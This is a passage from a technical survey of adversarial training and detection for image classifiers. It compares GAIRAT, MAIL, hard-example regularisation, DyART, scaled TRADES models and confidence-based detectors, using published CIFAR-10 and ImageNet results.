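| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Rescaling made the attack weaker against the other two networks but much stronger against GAIRAT. GAIRAT's worst result is about three points below the worst for standard training, although GAIRAT scored seven points higher under ordinary 20-step PGD.

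The comparison is imperfect. The figures for the usual attacks come from the original GAIRAT paper, which tested networks saved at the end of training. Hitaj and colleagues ran the rescaled attacks on their retrained GAIRAT network and on public versions of the other two. The network from standard training had also overfitted by the end of its run. Its best saved version kept 51.28% accuracy under five-start PGD, so the real gap may be larger.

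### Why reweighting can mask gradients

In the earlier cases of gradient masking, the logits were so large that the gradient vanished, and dividing them helped the attack. Multiplying the logits helps the attack on GAIRAT, which suggests that its logits are too close together.

The gradient that PGD follows with the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = Σₖ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_y),

where y is the correct class and k runs over the wrong ones. Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its probability. Suppose that the correct class has a logit of 1, its closest rival has 0.9 and the other eight classes have 0. The rival then has only 24% of the total probability of the wrong classes, and most of the pull is towards eight classes that are much less likely to win. After multiplication by 10, the rival has 99.9%, so PGD heads almost entirely for the class most likely to overtake the correct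 one.

GAIRAT's weights could produce logits like these. If an image is still classified correctly after all ten PGD steps, its weight is almost zero, so training does little to raise the correct class's score any further. Standard training keeps the image at full weight and continues to raise that score. GAIRAT can therefore satisfy its objective by making this particular attack fail, without moving the boundary far enough to stop a better one. Hitaj and colleagues blame the bias that the weights introduce, but they did not test whether low weights on these images lead to small gaps between the logits.

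Several later results fit the diagnosis. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports that GAIRAT did much worse under three of AutoAttack's four attacks than under the other, a version of PGD. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found that GAIRAT did worse under black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, than under 100-step PGD, which does. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the drop under the Carlini-Wagner attack to extreme weights, with many images weighted below 0.2.

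GAIRAT kept some robustness. Hitaj and colleagues point out that its accuracy stayed above 40% under their attack, whereas PGD reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about zero.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also reported 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with 500,000 extra images. The same training without their weights had reached 59.53%. In this version, the weight only divided each image's stability term between a PGD example and a Carlini-Wagner example, so safe images still counted in full. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of GAIRAT's original weighting.

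### Continuous weights from probabilities

The problem may be the step count rather than the idea of weighting by distance. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu et al., 2021) shows an image that GAIRAT would have treated as safe because it survived 50 steps of ordinary PGD. The attack had stalled after about 14 steps, and a version with momentum and a search for the best step size fooled the network on the 15th.

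Their method, Margin-Aware Instance reweighting Learning (MAIL), replaces κ with a probabilistic margin m, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the others. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at a tie. Wang and colleagues tried it on the original images and on the attacked ones, and chose the attacked ones because the results were slightly better. The weight is

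w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(m − β))),

where β is the margin at which the weight is one half and γ sets how steeply it falls. The weights are equal for the first 74 passes, and the trainer then rescales them to average one in each batch.

MAIL has several versions. MAIL-AT applies the weights to the ordinary adversarial training loss, with γ = 10 and β = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES applies them only to the stability term of TRADES, with γ = 2 and β = 0, and leaves the loss on ordinary images unweighted.

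With these settings, an attacked image exactly at a tie has a weight of 0.5 in MAIL-TRADES but 0.007 in MAIL-AT, before rescaling. The largest possible ratio between two images' weights is about 7 in MAIL-TRADES and over three million in MAIL-AT. MAIL-AT measures distance differently from GAIRAT but, like GAIRAT, gives safe images almost no weight.

Wang and colleagues ran every method five times on CIFAR-10 and reported the averages:

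| Training | ResNet-18, clean | 100-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% | 87.80% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% | 86.30% | 40.30% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% | 84.83% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% | 86.36% | 53.40% |
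| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% | 84.00% | 53.90% |

GAIRAT's accuracy is six points higher than standard training's under PGD but more than eleven points lower under AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner results also count against the explanation in the GAIRAT paper's appendix. Standard training used PGD too, so it had the same mismatch between training and test attacks, but it kept 51.61% accuracy under that attack.

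Using the probabilistic margin undid most of this damage, but MAIL-AT was still slightly worse than standard training under AutoAttack on both networks, despite its six-point gain under PGD. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* reports the same pattern for GAIRAT and MAIL, and suggests that both give too little weight to images that are harder to attack.

MAIL-TRADES is the only weighted method in the table that beats its unweighted counterpart under AutoAttack. It gained 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the WideResNet, but lost more than two points of clean accuracy on each. TRADES already has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, so adjusting it might have produced some of this gain without the weights, especially on the larger network.

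Which part of the loss receives the weights may also matter. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had combined GAIRAT with TRADES, but they weighted the loss for ordinary images, which trains the network to fit the labels. In Wang and colleagues' test on a ResNet-18, this combination had 44.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly four points below plain TRADES. MAIL-TRADES instead weights the stability term, which only penalizes changes in the prediction under attack. The two methods also measure distance differently and use different weight curves, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of where the weights are applied.

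### Attacking only part of each batch

If images far from the boundary contribute little, a trainer could save time by not attacking them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, ran PGD on only a quarter of each batch. For the first two passes, every image had the same chance of selection. After that, the chance was proportional to 1/(|M| + ε), where M is the logit margin and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss combined the average over the attacked images with the average over the whole batch in unattacked form.

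For four images with margins of 0.5, 2, 8 and −8, the probabilities of being drawn first are 73%, 18%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The last image is misclassified by a wide margin but has the same probability as the third, which is classified correctly by an equally wide margin, whereas GAIRAT would give the misclassified image the highest weight.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18:

| Images attacked in training | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD |
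|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |

Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a 22% reduction that Ye and colleagues overstate as nearly twofold. They name AutoAttack in their test plan but report only PGD results. After what happened to GAIRAT, a method that chooses images by logit margin needs to be tested with AutoAttack, the stronger of the two. Their full adversarial training was also weak, scoring about eleven points lower under PGD than Wang and colleagues' did with the same architecture.

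The retest by Asante and colleagues found no advantage for margin-based selection over random selection on CIFAR-10, and mixed results on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, attacking 20% of each batch led to 12.8% robust accuracy with margin-based selection and 10.2% with random selection. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, margin-based selection was worse, at 5.9% against 8.8%. Margin-based runs on CIFAR-10 also took about 100 minutes, while full adversarial training took 19. Logit margins take little compute, so the extra time probably comes from the implementation.

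Asante and colleagues select images by local stability instead. They alter each image slightly, for example by flipping, shifting or erasing part of it, and compute

s = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where f gives the logits and x′ is the altered image. PGD then attacks the images with the highest scores, and the rest of the batch stays unperturbed. This was partly a response to their theorem that a large logit margin can hide a steep slope.

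| Dataset | Full adversarial training, 50-step PGD | Attacking the least stable 20% | Training time, full | Training time, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.9% | 93.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.1% | 38.5% | 19 min | 16 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.3% | 37 min | 16 min |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.8% | 12.9% | 230 min | 114 min |

The score contains a slope but no margin, so it doesn't measure distance to the boundary. It also isn't very local, because a mirrored photograph is usually much further from the original than a perturbation of 8/255 could reach. The score therefore partly measures how well the network handles ordinary changes. The results may still be useful for reducing computation, but these tests, too, used no attack stronger than PGD.

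### The case against emphasising hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue for nearly the opposite policy. They define hard images as the unattacked training images that the network misclassifies most often over the first 90 passes. In their view, adversarial training can fit these images only by memorising them, which makes the network less robust on new images.

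A test for memorisation compared a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one trained without the 5,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on those 5,000 images was up to 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. By contrast, a network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of them correctly under attack.

A second experiment used only 10,000 images for training. With ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 gave 77.6% clean accuracy and the easiest gave 78.5%. With adversarial training, the easiest gave 39.6% robust accuracy and the hardest gave 8.7%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

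Removing the hardest 10,000 images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.71%. These figures come from A³ (adaptive auto attack), which gives results close to AutoAttack's. But removing the hard images also cut clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, and removing more than about 20% of the training set reduced the gain in robustness.

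Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels. If s is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the target probability for its correct class is

1 − (1 − λ)s,

and the other classes share the rest equally. With λ = 0.5, the setting for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 and the hardest gets 0.5. The average is about 0.9. The trainer starts using these labels after the 90th of 110 passes, just before the learning rate falls. The table compares this method with several alternatives on a WideResNet-28-10:

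| Change to standard adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, A³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Soften all labels equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Give harder images less weight | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| Soften harder images' labels more | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Softening all labels equally had almost no effect on robustness, so the benefit depends on which labels the trainer softens. The setup in the fourth row is the closest to a direct test of the reverse of GAIRAT's idea, and it raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, softening labels in proportion to difficulty raised robust accuracy from 27.36% to 29.33%.

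Label smoothing can produce false robustness, and the results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, showed some sign of this. Accuracy rose by 24 points under PGD but by only 7 under A³. On CIFAR-10, it rose by about two points under both PGD and A³, and by one point under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

### Whether the two sides mean the same images

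Both camps call their chosen images difficult, but they measure difficulty differently. The conflict with GAIRAT is less complete than it looks from part of Lee and colleagues' theory, which defines a hard example as one close to the boundary. In their experiments, they count an image as hard if the network often misclassifies it without any attack. An image can be close to the boundary but stay on the correct side of it throughout training, and it would then not count as hard in these experiments.

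| Type of image | GAIRAT | Selection by margin | Softening by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by a wide margin without an attack | Highest weight | Rarely attacked | Softest label, if misclassified often |
| Correct but close to the boundary | High weight | Often attacked | Label almost unchanged, if usually correct |
| Correct and far from the boundary | Almost no weight | Rarely attacked | Label unchanged |

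The clearest disagreement is over images that the network misclassifies before any attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention the option of discarding those far on the wrong side of the decision boundary as outliers, but they chose to give all the misclassified images large weights. MAIL also gives its largest weights to images with strongly negative margins, although it measures the margins after the attack.

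The standard WideResNet in the GAIRAT paper misclassified 13% of test images without an attack and another 35% only under PGD. The shares among training images will be different, but the hardest 10% or 20% in the experiments by Lee and colleagues could consist largely of images that are misclassified even without an attack.

The evidence on that group favours Lee and colleagues. They gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing the same images raised it to 48.81%. If fitting these images correctly were important for robustness, random labels should have lowered accuracy much more.

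Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the growing number of safe images, while Lee and colleagues attribute it to the memorisation of hard ones. In Lee and colleagues' training curves, when the learning rate falls, robust accuracy starts to rise on hard training images and drop on test images. Accuracy on easy images hardly changes. The evidence for the first explanation is GAIRAT's lower error under 20-step PGD, but GAIRAT's gradients mislead this kind of attack.

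There is much less disagreement about images that are correctly classified but close to the boundary. MAIL-TRADES improved accuracy under AutoAttack by strengthening the stability term for vulnerable images. Lee and colleagues weakened the same term for hard images and softened their labels, which raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 54.08% to 55.19%. Both results can hold if extra weight helps on images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked, and hurts on images that it misclassifies even without an attack. Neither paper tests this distinction directly. In the previous section's experiment, weakening the attack on images within 0.8/255 of the boundary cut robustness very little, which suggests that even among correctly classified images, it may not be best to give the very nearest the most weight.

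## Controlling how the boundary moves during training

All the images in a batch share one set of network weights, so a training step that moves the decision boundary away from one image can move it towards another. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens and designed a training method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), to make it rarer.

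The experiment used two partly trained ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, one with only ordinary training and no robustness, and one with adversarial training and 42% accuracy under PGD. Each network then received one step of standard adversarial training on one batch, with a budget of 8/255. Among the correctly classified images less than 8/255 from the boundary, the step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step used attacked versions of these same images.

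These shares come from a single batch per network and exclude images for which the search did not find a good nearest boundary point. But when Xu and colleagues followed a whole training run, the share fell over time and never reached zero.

### The speed of the boundary

To get these figures, they needed the rate at which an image's distance to the boundary changes as the weights change. Let φ(x, θ) be the logit margin of the correct class, x the fixed image, and x̂ the nearest boundary point, which moves as the weights θ change. For L2 distance, the derivation has four steps, with primes for rates of change:

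1. The point x̂ stays on the boundary, so φ(x̂, θ) stays at zero, and ∇ₓφ · x̂′ + ∇θφ · θ′ = 0.
2. If u is the unit vector from x to x̂, only movement along u changes the distance, so the speed is s = u · x̂′.
3. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, and φ falls to zero along it, so ∇ₓφ = −‖∇ₓφ‖ u.
4. Combining these gives s = ∇θφ · θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ‖, with both gradients taken at x̂.

The numerator is the rate at which the new weights raise the logit margin at the old boundary point. The steeper φ is at that point, the less the boundary has to move to bring the margin back to zero. For L-infinity, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The L2 formula is equivalent to the distance gradient from MMA training, and Xu and colleagues prove the L-infinity version. Both formulas also hold at a boundary point that is only locally the nearest, which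 is usually the best a search can find.

The linear classifier from the first section shows how images can conflict. The class A image at (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary. Suppose the batch also has a class B image at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.3 from the boundary on the other side. The table gives the boundary's speeds, per unit of step size, for three updates that raise the logit margins at the nearest boundary points.

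| Image | Distance | Speed, training on A only | Speed, A and B weighted equally | Speed, each weighted by exp(−3 × distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +0.408 | +0.004 | −0.041 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.404 | −0.002 | +0.042 |

Training on A alone moves the boundary towards B almost as fast as it moves the boundary away from A. When A and B have equal weights, their effects nearly cancel, but the boundary still moves slowly towards B, the more vulnerable image. The exponential weights, 0.30 for A and 0.41 for B, are enough to reverse this movement.

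### The loss that DyART uses

DyART assigns each correctly classified image a cost that depends on its distance d to the boundary:

h(d) = exp(−αd)/α if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The loss falls as the distance grows, fastest when the distance is small. A step that lowers the total loss can still bring the boundary closer to some images, but the same reduction in distance adds the most loss for the images that are already closest. The threshold r₀ limits the distance that training aims for, as d_max does in MMA training.

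The full loss is the average cross-entropy on unperturbed images plus λ times the average penalty. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 and λ = 1000. They start with ten epochs of ordinary training, because the method can enlarge an image's distance to the boundary only once the network classifies the image correctly.

These settings favor vulnerable images only weakly. The slope of the cost gives an image on the boundary a weight of 1 and an image 16/255 away a weight of exp(−3 × 16/255) = 0.83. Before the division by ‖∇ₓφ‖, the most vulnerable image therefore counts only 1.2 times as much as the furthest one below the threshold.

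### The smoothed boundary

Xu and colleagues find boundary points with FAB, which at every iteration approximates the boundary with each rival class separately. That takes about as many backward passes as there are classes, which is too slow for training. DyART therefore smooths the highest wrong score, as MMA training does:

Φ = z_y − (1/β) log Σ exp(βzₖ)

The search now has a single boundary, Φ = 0, and needs one backward pass per iteration regardless of the number of classes. MMA training in effect sets β = 1, while DyART uses β = 5, which brings the smoothed boundary closer to the real one. For ten classes, the true logit margin on the smoothed boundary is at most 0.44 with β = 5, compared with at most 2.2 with β = 1.

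The search can overestimate the distance to the smoothed boundary. At the nearest point under L-infinity, any colour value that has changed by less than the maximum must have a gradient of zero, because otherwise changing it further would have reached the boundary with a smaller maximum change. DyART's 20-iteration search rarely finds a point that meets this condition, so Xu and colleagues check only that the point is close to the boundary and that most of the values changed by the maximum moved in the right direction. About 95% of the points pass, and training discards the rest.

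Even with the smoothing, a training step on a ResNet-18 took 1,171 milliseconds. Standard adversarial training took 531 and ordinary training 46.

### How robust DyART networks are

Xu and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 with DyART and several other methods, then tested them with AutoAttack at five budgets. The table shows three of the budgets. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

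| Training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 20.40% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
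| DyART, α = 0 | 85.10% | 71.67% | 54.78% | 21.55% |

At 8/255, DyART had 1.5 points higher robust accuracy than standard training and almost the same clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART had 18.02% robust accuracy and 49.71% clean accuracy, compared with 16.46% and 48.09% for standard training.

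MAIL-TRADES did four points worse than plain TRADES here, although it had beaten TRADES in its developers' own tests. Xu and colleagues used different settings for its weights, so its advantage may depend on careful tuning.

The last row of the table casts doubt on the idea behind DyART's loss. With α = 0, every image within the threshold has the same weight, as in MMA training, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was no lower. The ten-point lead over MMA must therefore come from something else. The two methods also differ in how they search for the boundary, whether they divide by the slope, and their distance thresholds (16/255 for DyART and 32/255 for MMA).

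A larger α mainly changes which perturbation sizes the network is robust to. Raising it from 3 to 8 increased clean accuracy to 86.36% and robust accuracy at 4/255 to 72.29%, but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 53.93%.

DyART reduced the conflict between images. In the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, one step of standard adversarial training moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of the images that were within 4/255 of it, compared with 15.3% for one DyART step. Measuring the same share with α = 0 would show whether the exponential cost caused this reduction.

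### The earlier large-margin loss

In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) also trained networks to enlarge the distance to the boundary. Instead of searching for the boundary, they estimated the distance from the original image alone, as DeepFool does in its first step. For each rival class, the estimate d̃ is the correct class's logit minus the rival's, divided by the norm of that difference's gradient.

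The loss for each rival class is max(0, γ − d̃), where γ is the desired distance. A misclassified image has a negative d̃, so its penalty is larger than γ. Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to the network's intermediate layers, and wanted it to help with small or mislabelled training sets as well as attacks. On MNIST with 80% of the training labels wrong, one version reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

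The evidence of robustness came from FGSM and an iterative version of it. On ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 0.1, the new loss raised accuracy under FGSM from 33% to 44%. But the 33% came from a network with no defence, so the attack was too weak to test either network's robustness well.

The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the logit margin keeps falling at the same rate all the way to the boundary. If the margin at distance δ from the image along some direction is 1 − δ − 6δ², its value and rate of fall at the image are both 1, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1. But the margin reaches zero at δ = 1/3.

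Computing the full gradient of d̃ with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, which take much more memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant in each update. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy between this shortcut and the full calculation. But the shortcut can favor weight changes that don't move the boundary.

Scaling up all the weights and the constant in the linear example is such a change. With the denominator fixed at 5, d̃ at (1, 1) appears to grow at a rate of 2/5 = 0.4, while the speed formula correctly gives zero. The large-margin loss can therefore encourage larger logits without making the network more robust, and larger logits can mask gradients.

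### Which parts of DyART matter

In August 2025, *Does simple trump complex?* tested the differences between the two methods with VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The researchers began with the loss from Elsayed and colleagues, applied only to the input and the highest-scoring wrong class. They then tried adding parts of DyART: an initial period of ordinary training (the burn-in), the exponential cost, FAB's distance measurements and the smoothed boundary. They also trained networks with DyART itself, without its weight averaging or extra data.

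The table shows the networks selected for robustness. The PGD column gives accuracy under the untargeted, cross-entropy version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
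| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The paper concludes that the burn-in and the exponential cost both improve robustness, but the AutoAttack results don't support this. The network with 49.26% accuracy under PGD appeared robust only because of gradient masking. Almost every image had adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, but PGD failed to find them for about half of the images.

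They attribute DyART's 33.24% to its more accurate distance gradient, the main element missing from the other versions. This fits the rescaling argument, and the α = 0 result suggests that the exponential cost is not essential. But the experiment does not isolate the gradient's effect, because DyART also used the burn-in, the exponential cost, the smoothed boundary and a λ of 1000, while the runs with FAB kept λ at 25. Removing one part of DyART at a time would be a better test.

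The right gradient also doesn't guarantee robustness. Another DyART network from the same search, selected for clean accuracy, kept 18.77% accuracy under PGD but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. The study did not include a VGG-16 with standard adversarial training, so it doesn't establish whether DyART gained more robustness for its 16-point loss in clean accuracy than the standard method would have.

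### What the leading models do differently

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading RobustBench network for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity with TRADES and the same 8/255 budget for every image, without using individual distances. They describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It ranked first in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first in June. None of the robust models that Bunzel analysed in July were from after 2024.

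The 75.28% in Bunzel's list is for a modified version of this network. RobustBench ranks that version second because an attack adapted to the modification reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

The table compares DyART with TRADES networks of increasing size, trained on increasing amounts of data. The results without synthetic images come from Xu and colleagues. The TRADES networks trained with 20 and 50 million synthetic images come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and those trained with 300 million come from Bartoldson and colleagues.

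| Training | Architecture | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 82.92% | 54.28% |
| DyART | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 85.55% | 54.69% |
| DyART | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
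| TRADES | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leader is 19.4 points ahead of the TRADES network trained without synthetic images. About 13 of those points appear with 20 million synthetic images and the same architecture, and the other 6.4 with larger networks and still more data. Some of the 13-point gain probably comes from longer training and other settings, but it is still far larger than DyART's 0.4-point lead over TRADES. DyART itself gained 9.2 points from 10 million synthetic images and longer training. Xu and colleagues did not retune it for the extra data, and it might have scored higher than 63.89% with retuning.

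RobustBench also has a closer comparison for helper-based adversarial training, which tries to stop the boundary from moving further out than necessary. With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million synthetic images, the method reached 60.97% robust and 88.16% clean accuracy. Another group's network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images reached 60.73% and 87.33%. On the smaller PreActResNet-18, the method gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy and 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Controlling distance again helped clean accuracy more than robustness.

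Size and data depend on each other. In one experiment in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, a network stopped improving after 500,000 generated images because it was too small to use more. Larger networks are not always better, though. The WideResNet-82-8 in the table has 79 million parameters and beat the WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million, with about the same amount of training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the test loss with the formula

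L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

No amount of scaling removes the constant E. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 2024-era GPUs. Handling distance better could still be useful if it reduced the computation needed, but none of these experiments compares this approach with TRADES at the scale of the leading models.

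Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network got wrong. Based on their answers, the team classified 727 as no longer clearly showing the original class. Some of these showed a different class. In those cases, the correct decision boundary is less than 8/255 from the original image, so a network that kept its original prediction everywhere within 8/255 would be wrong.

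## Rejecting inputs with low confidence

Even the most robust networks misclassify some attacked inputs, but a detector could still reject them. The simplest detector rejects every input that the network classifies with confidence below a threshold, and how well it works depends mostly on the attack.

### Confidence after different attacks

*Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen et al., 2021) compared 500 ordinary images with images from several attacks, measuring confidence as the gap between the two highest logits. The gap was small after DDN and EAD, another attack that seeks very small perturbations. It was large after PGD, which continues past the boundary.

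The PACA detector (pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts) adds the scores of two neural networks of the same design. One network checks the image for traces of the perturbation. The other takes as input the gradient of −log p with respect to the image, where p is the confidence. This gradient is a sum over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities, so it almost vanishes when p is near 1 and is usually much larger near the boundary. It also contains information about which pixels affect the classifier's output.

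The table gives detection accuracy on ImageNet against an oblivious attacker.

| What the detector looks at | DDN | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Logits only | 75.8% | 60.6% |
| Gradient only | 91.1% | 68.5% |
| Image only | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| Gradient and image (PACA) | 91.5% | 96.1% |

PACA also reached 99.3% on PGD, but an older detector that used only pixel statistics reached 99.7%. The gradient helped most with DDN. PACA did worse on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues ran with κ = 1, so the wrong class had to lead by at least one logit. That small lead may partly explain the worse result. Detection accuracy counts both missed attacks and rejected ordinary images as errors, so these figures don't give a false positive rate.

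They then added the detector's loss to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack's success rate on ImageNet fell from 77.8% to 7.0%, while the average perturbation grew by only about a tenth. I wouldn't read this as strong evidence of robustness. The attack had no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it could have replaced the image with an ordinary photograph of something else, which the detector would usually accept. The low success rate therefore means that the search failed to find inputs that exist, and a better search would probably succeed much more often.

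### What a threshold catches and misses

The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows the share of images that a detector would reject at two confidence thresholds.

| Images | Reject below 0.6 | Reject below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (false positive rate) | 3% | 12% |
| Minimum-norm attack | 95% | 99% |
| PGD, full budget | 2% | 8% |
| Minimum-norm attack that aims for 95% confidence | 0% | 0% |

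Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images come from the minimum-norm attack. The lower threshold catches 95 of them and rejects 297 ordinary images. The higher threshold catches four more of the attack images and rejects 891 more ordinary images. Both thresholds catch few PGD images and none from the last attack.

A confidence threshold forces the attacker to move the image further past the decision boundary. The extra distance depends on how steeply confidence rises there, and it is easy to calculate for the linear classifier from the first section. The image is at (1, 1), and the attacker needs a wrong answer that the detector accepts.

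| Threshold | Perturbation needed, original weights | Perturbation needed, weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

With the original weights, the 0.9 threshold doubles the attacker's work, but it also rejects the unattacked image, whose confidence is 0.88. With the larger weights, the detector easily accepts the unattacked image, but the threshold adds almost nothing to the attacker's work. An ordinary network is usually very confident on ordinary images, so it is closer to the second case.

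In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) used the AUC to measure how well confidence separates attacked images from ordinary ones on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. The AUC is the chance that a random ordinary image has higher confidence than a random attacked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.995 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 0.000 when the attack used κ = 10, which pushed confidence above 99%. It was also 0.000 for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD.

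A score of zero means that nearly all the attacked images had higher confidence than the ordinary ones. The defender could also reject inputs with suspiciously high confidence, but the attacker chooses κ and can pick a value that gives an attacked image the same confidence as an ordinary one.

### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, combined a threshold with a second detector that has the opposite weakness. The second detector looks at a late layer of the classifier and rounds the output of each unit to one of two or four levels, which gives a code for the image. A support vector machine (SVM) then compares the code c with stored codes cᵢ from ordinary and attacked images:

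f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here yᵢ indicates whether a stored code came from an attack, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Lu and colleagues found that images misclassified with high confidence tended to have unusual codes, which made them easy to detect. DeepFool's images were harder to detect because the attack changes an image just enough to change its predicted class. But the classifier has low confidence in its predictions for those images, so a confidence threshold can catch them.

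The detector divides the model's second-highest class probability by its highest and rejects the image if the ratio is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 0.25, which is the ratio for an image the model rates 60% likely to be a dog and 15% likely to be a cat. This rejected 7.2% of ordinary images, in addition to those that the SVM rejected.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that produced a wrong answer without being detected. The attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together. For comparison, Lu and colleagues also tested an earlier detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier.

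| Attack | SVM | SVM and threshold | Small network | Small network and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
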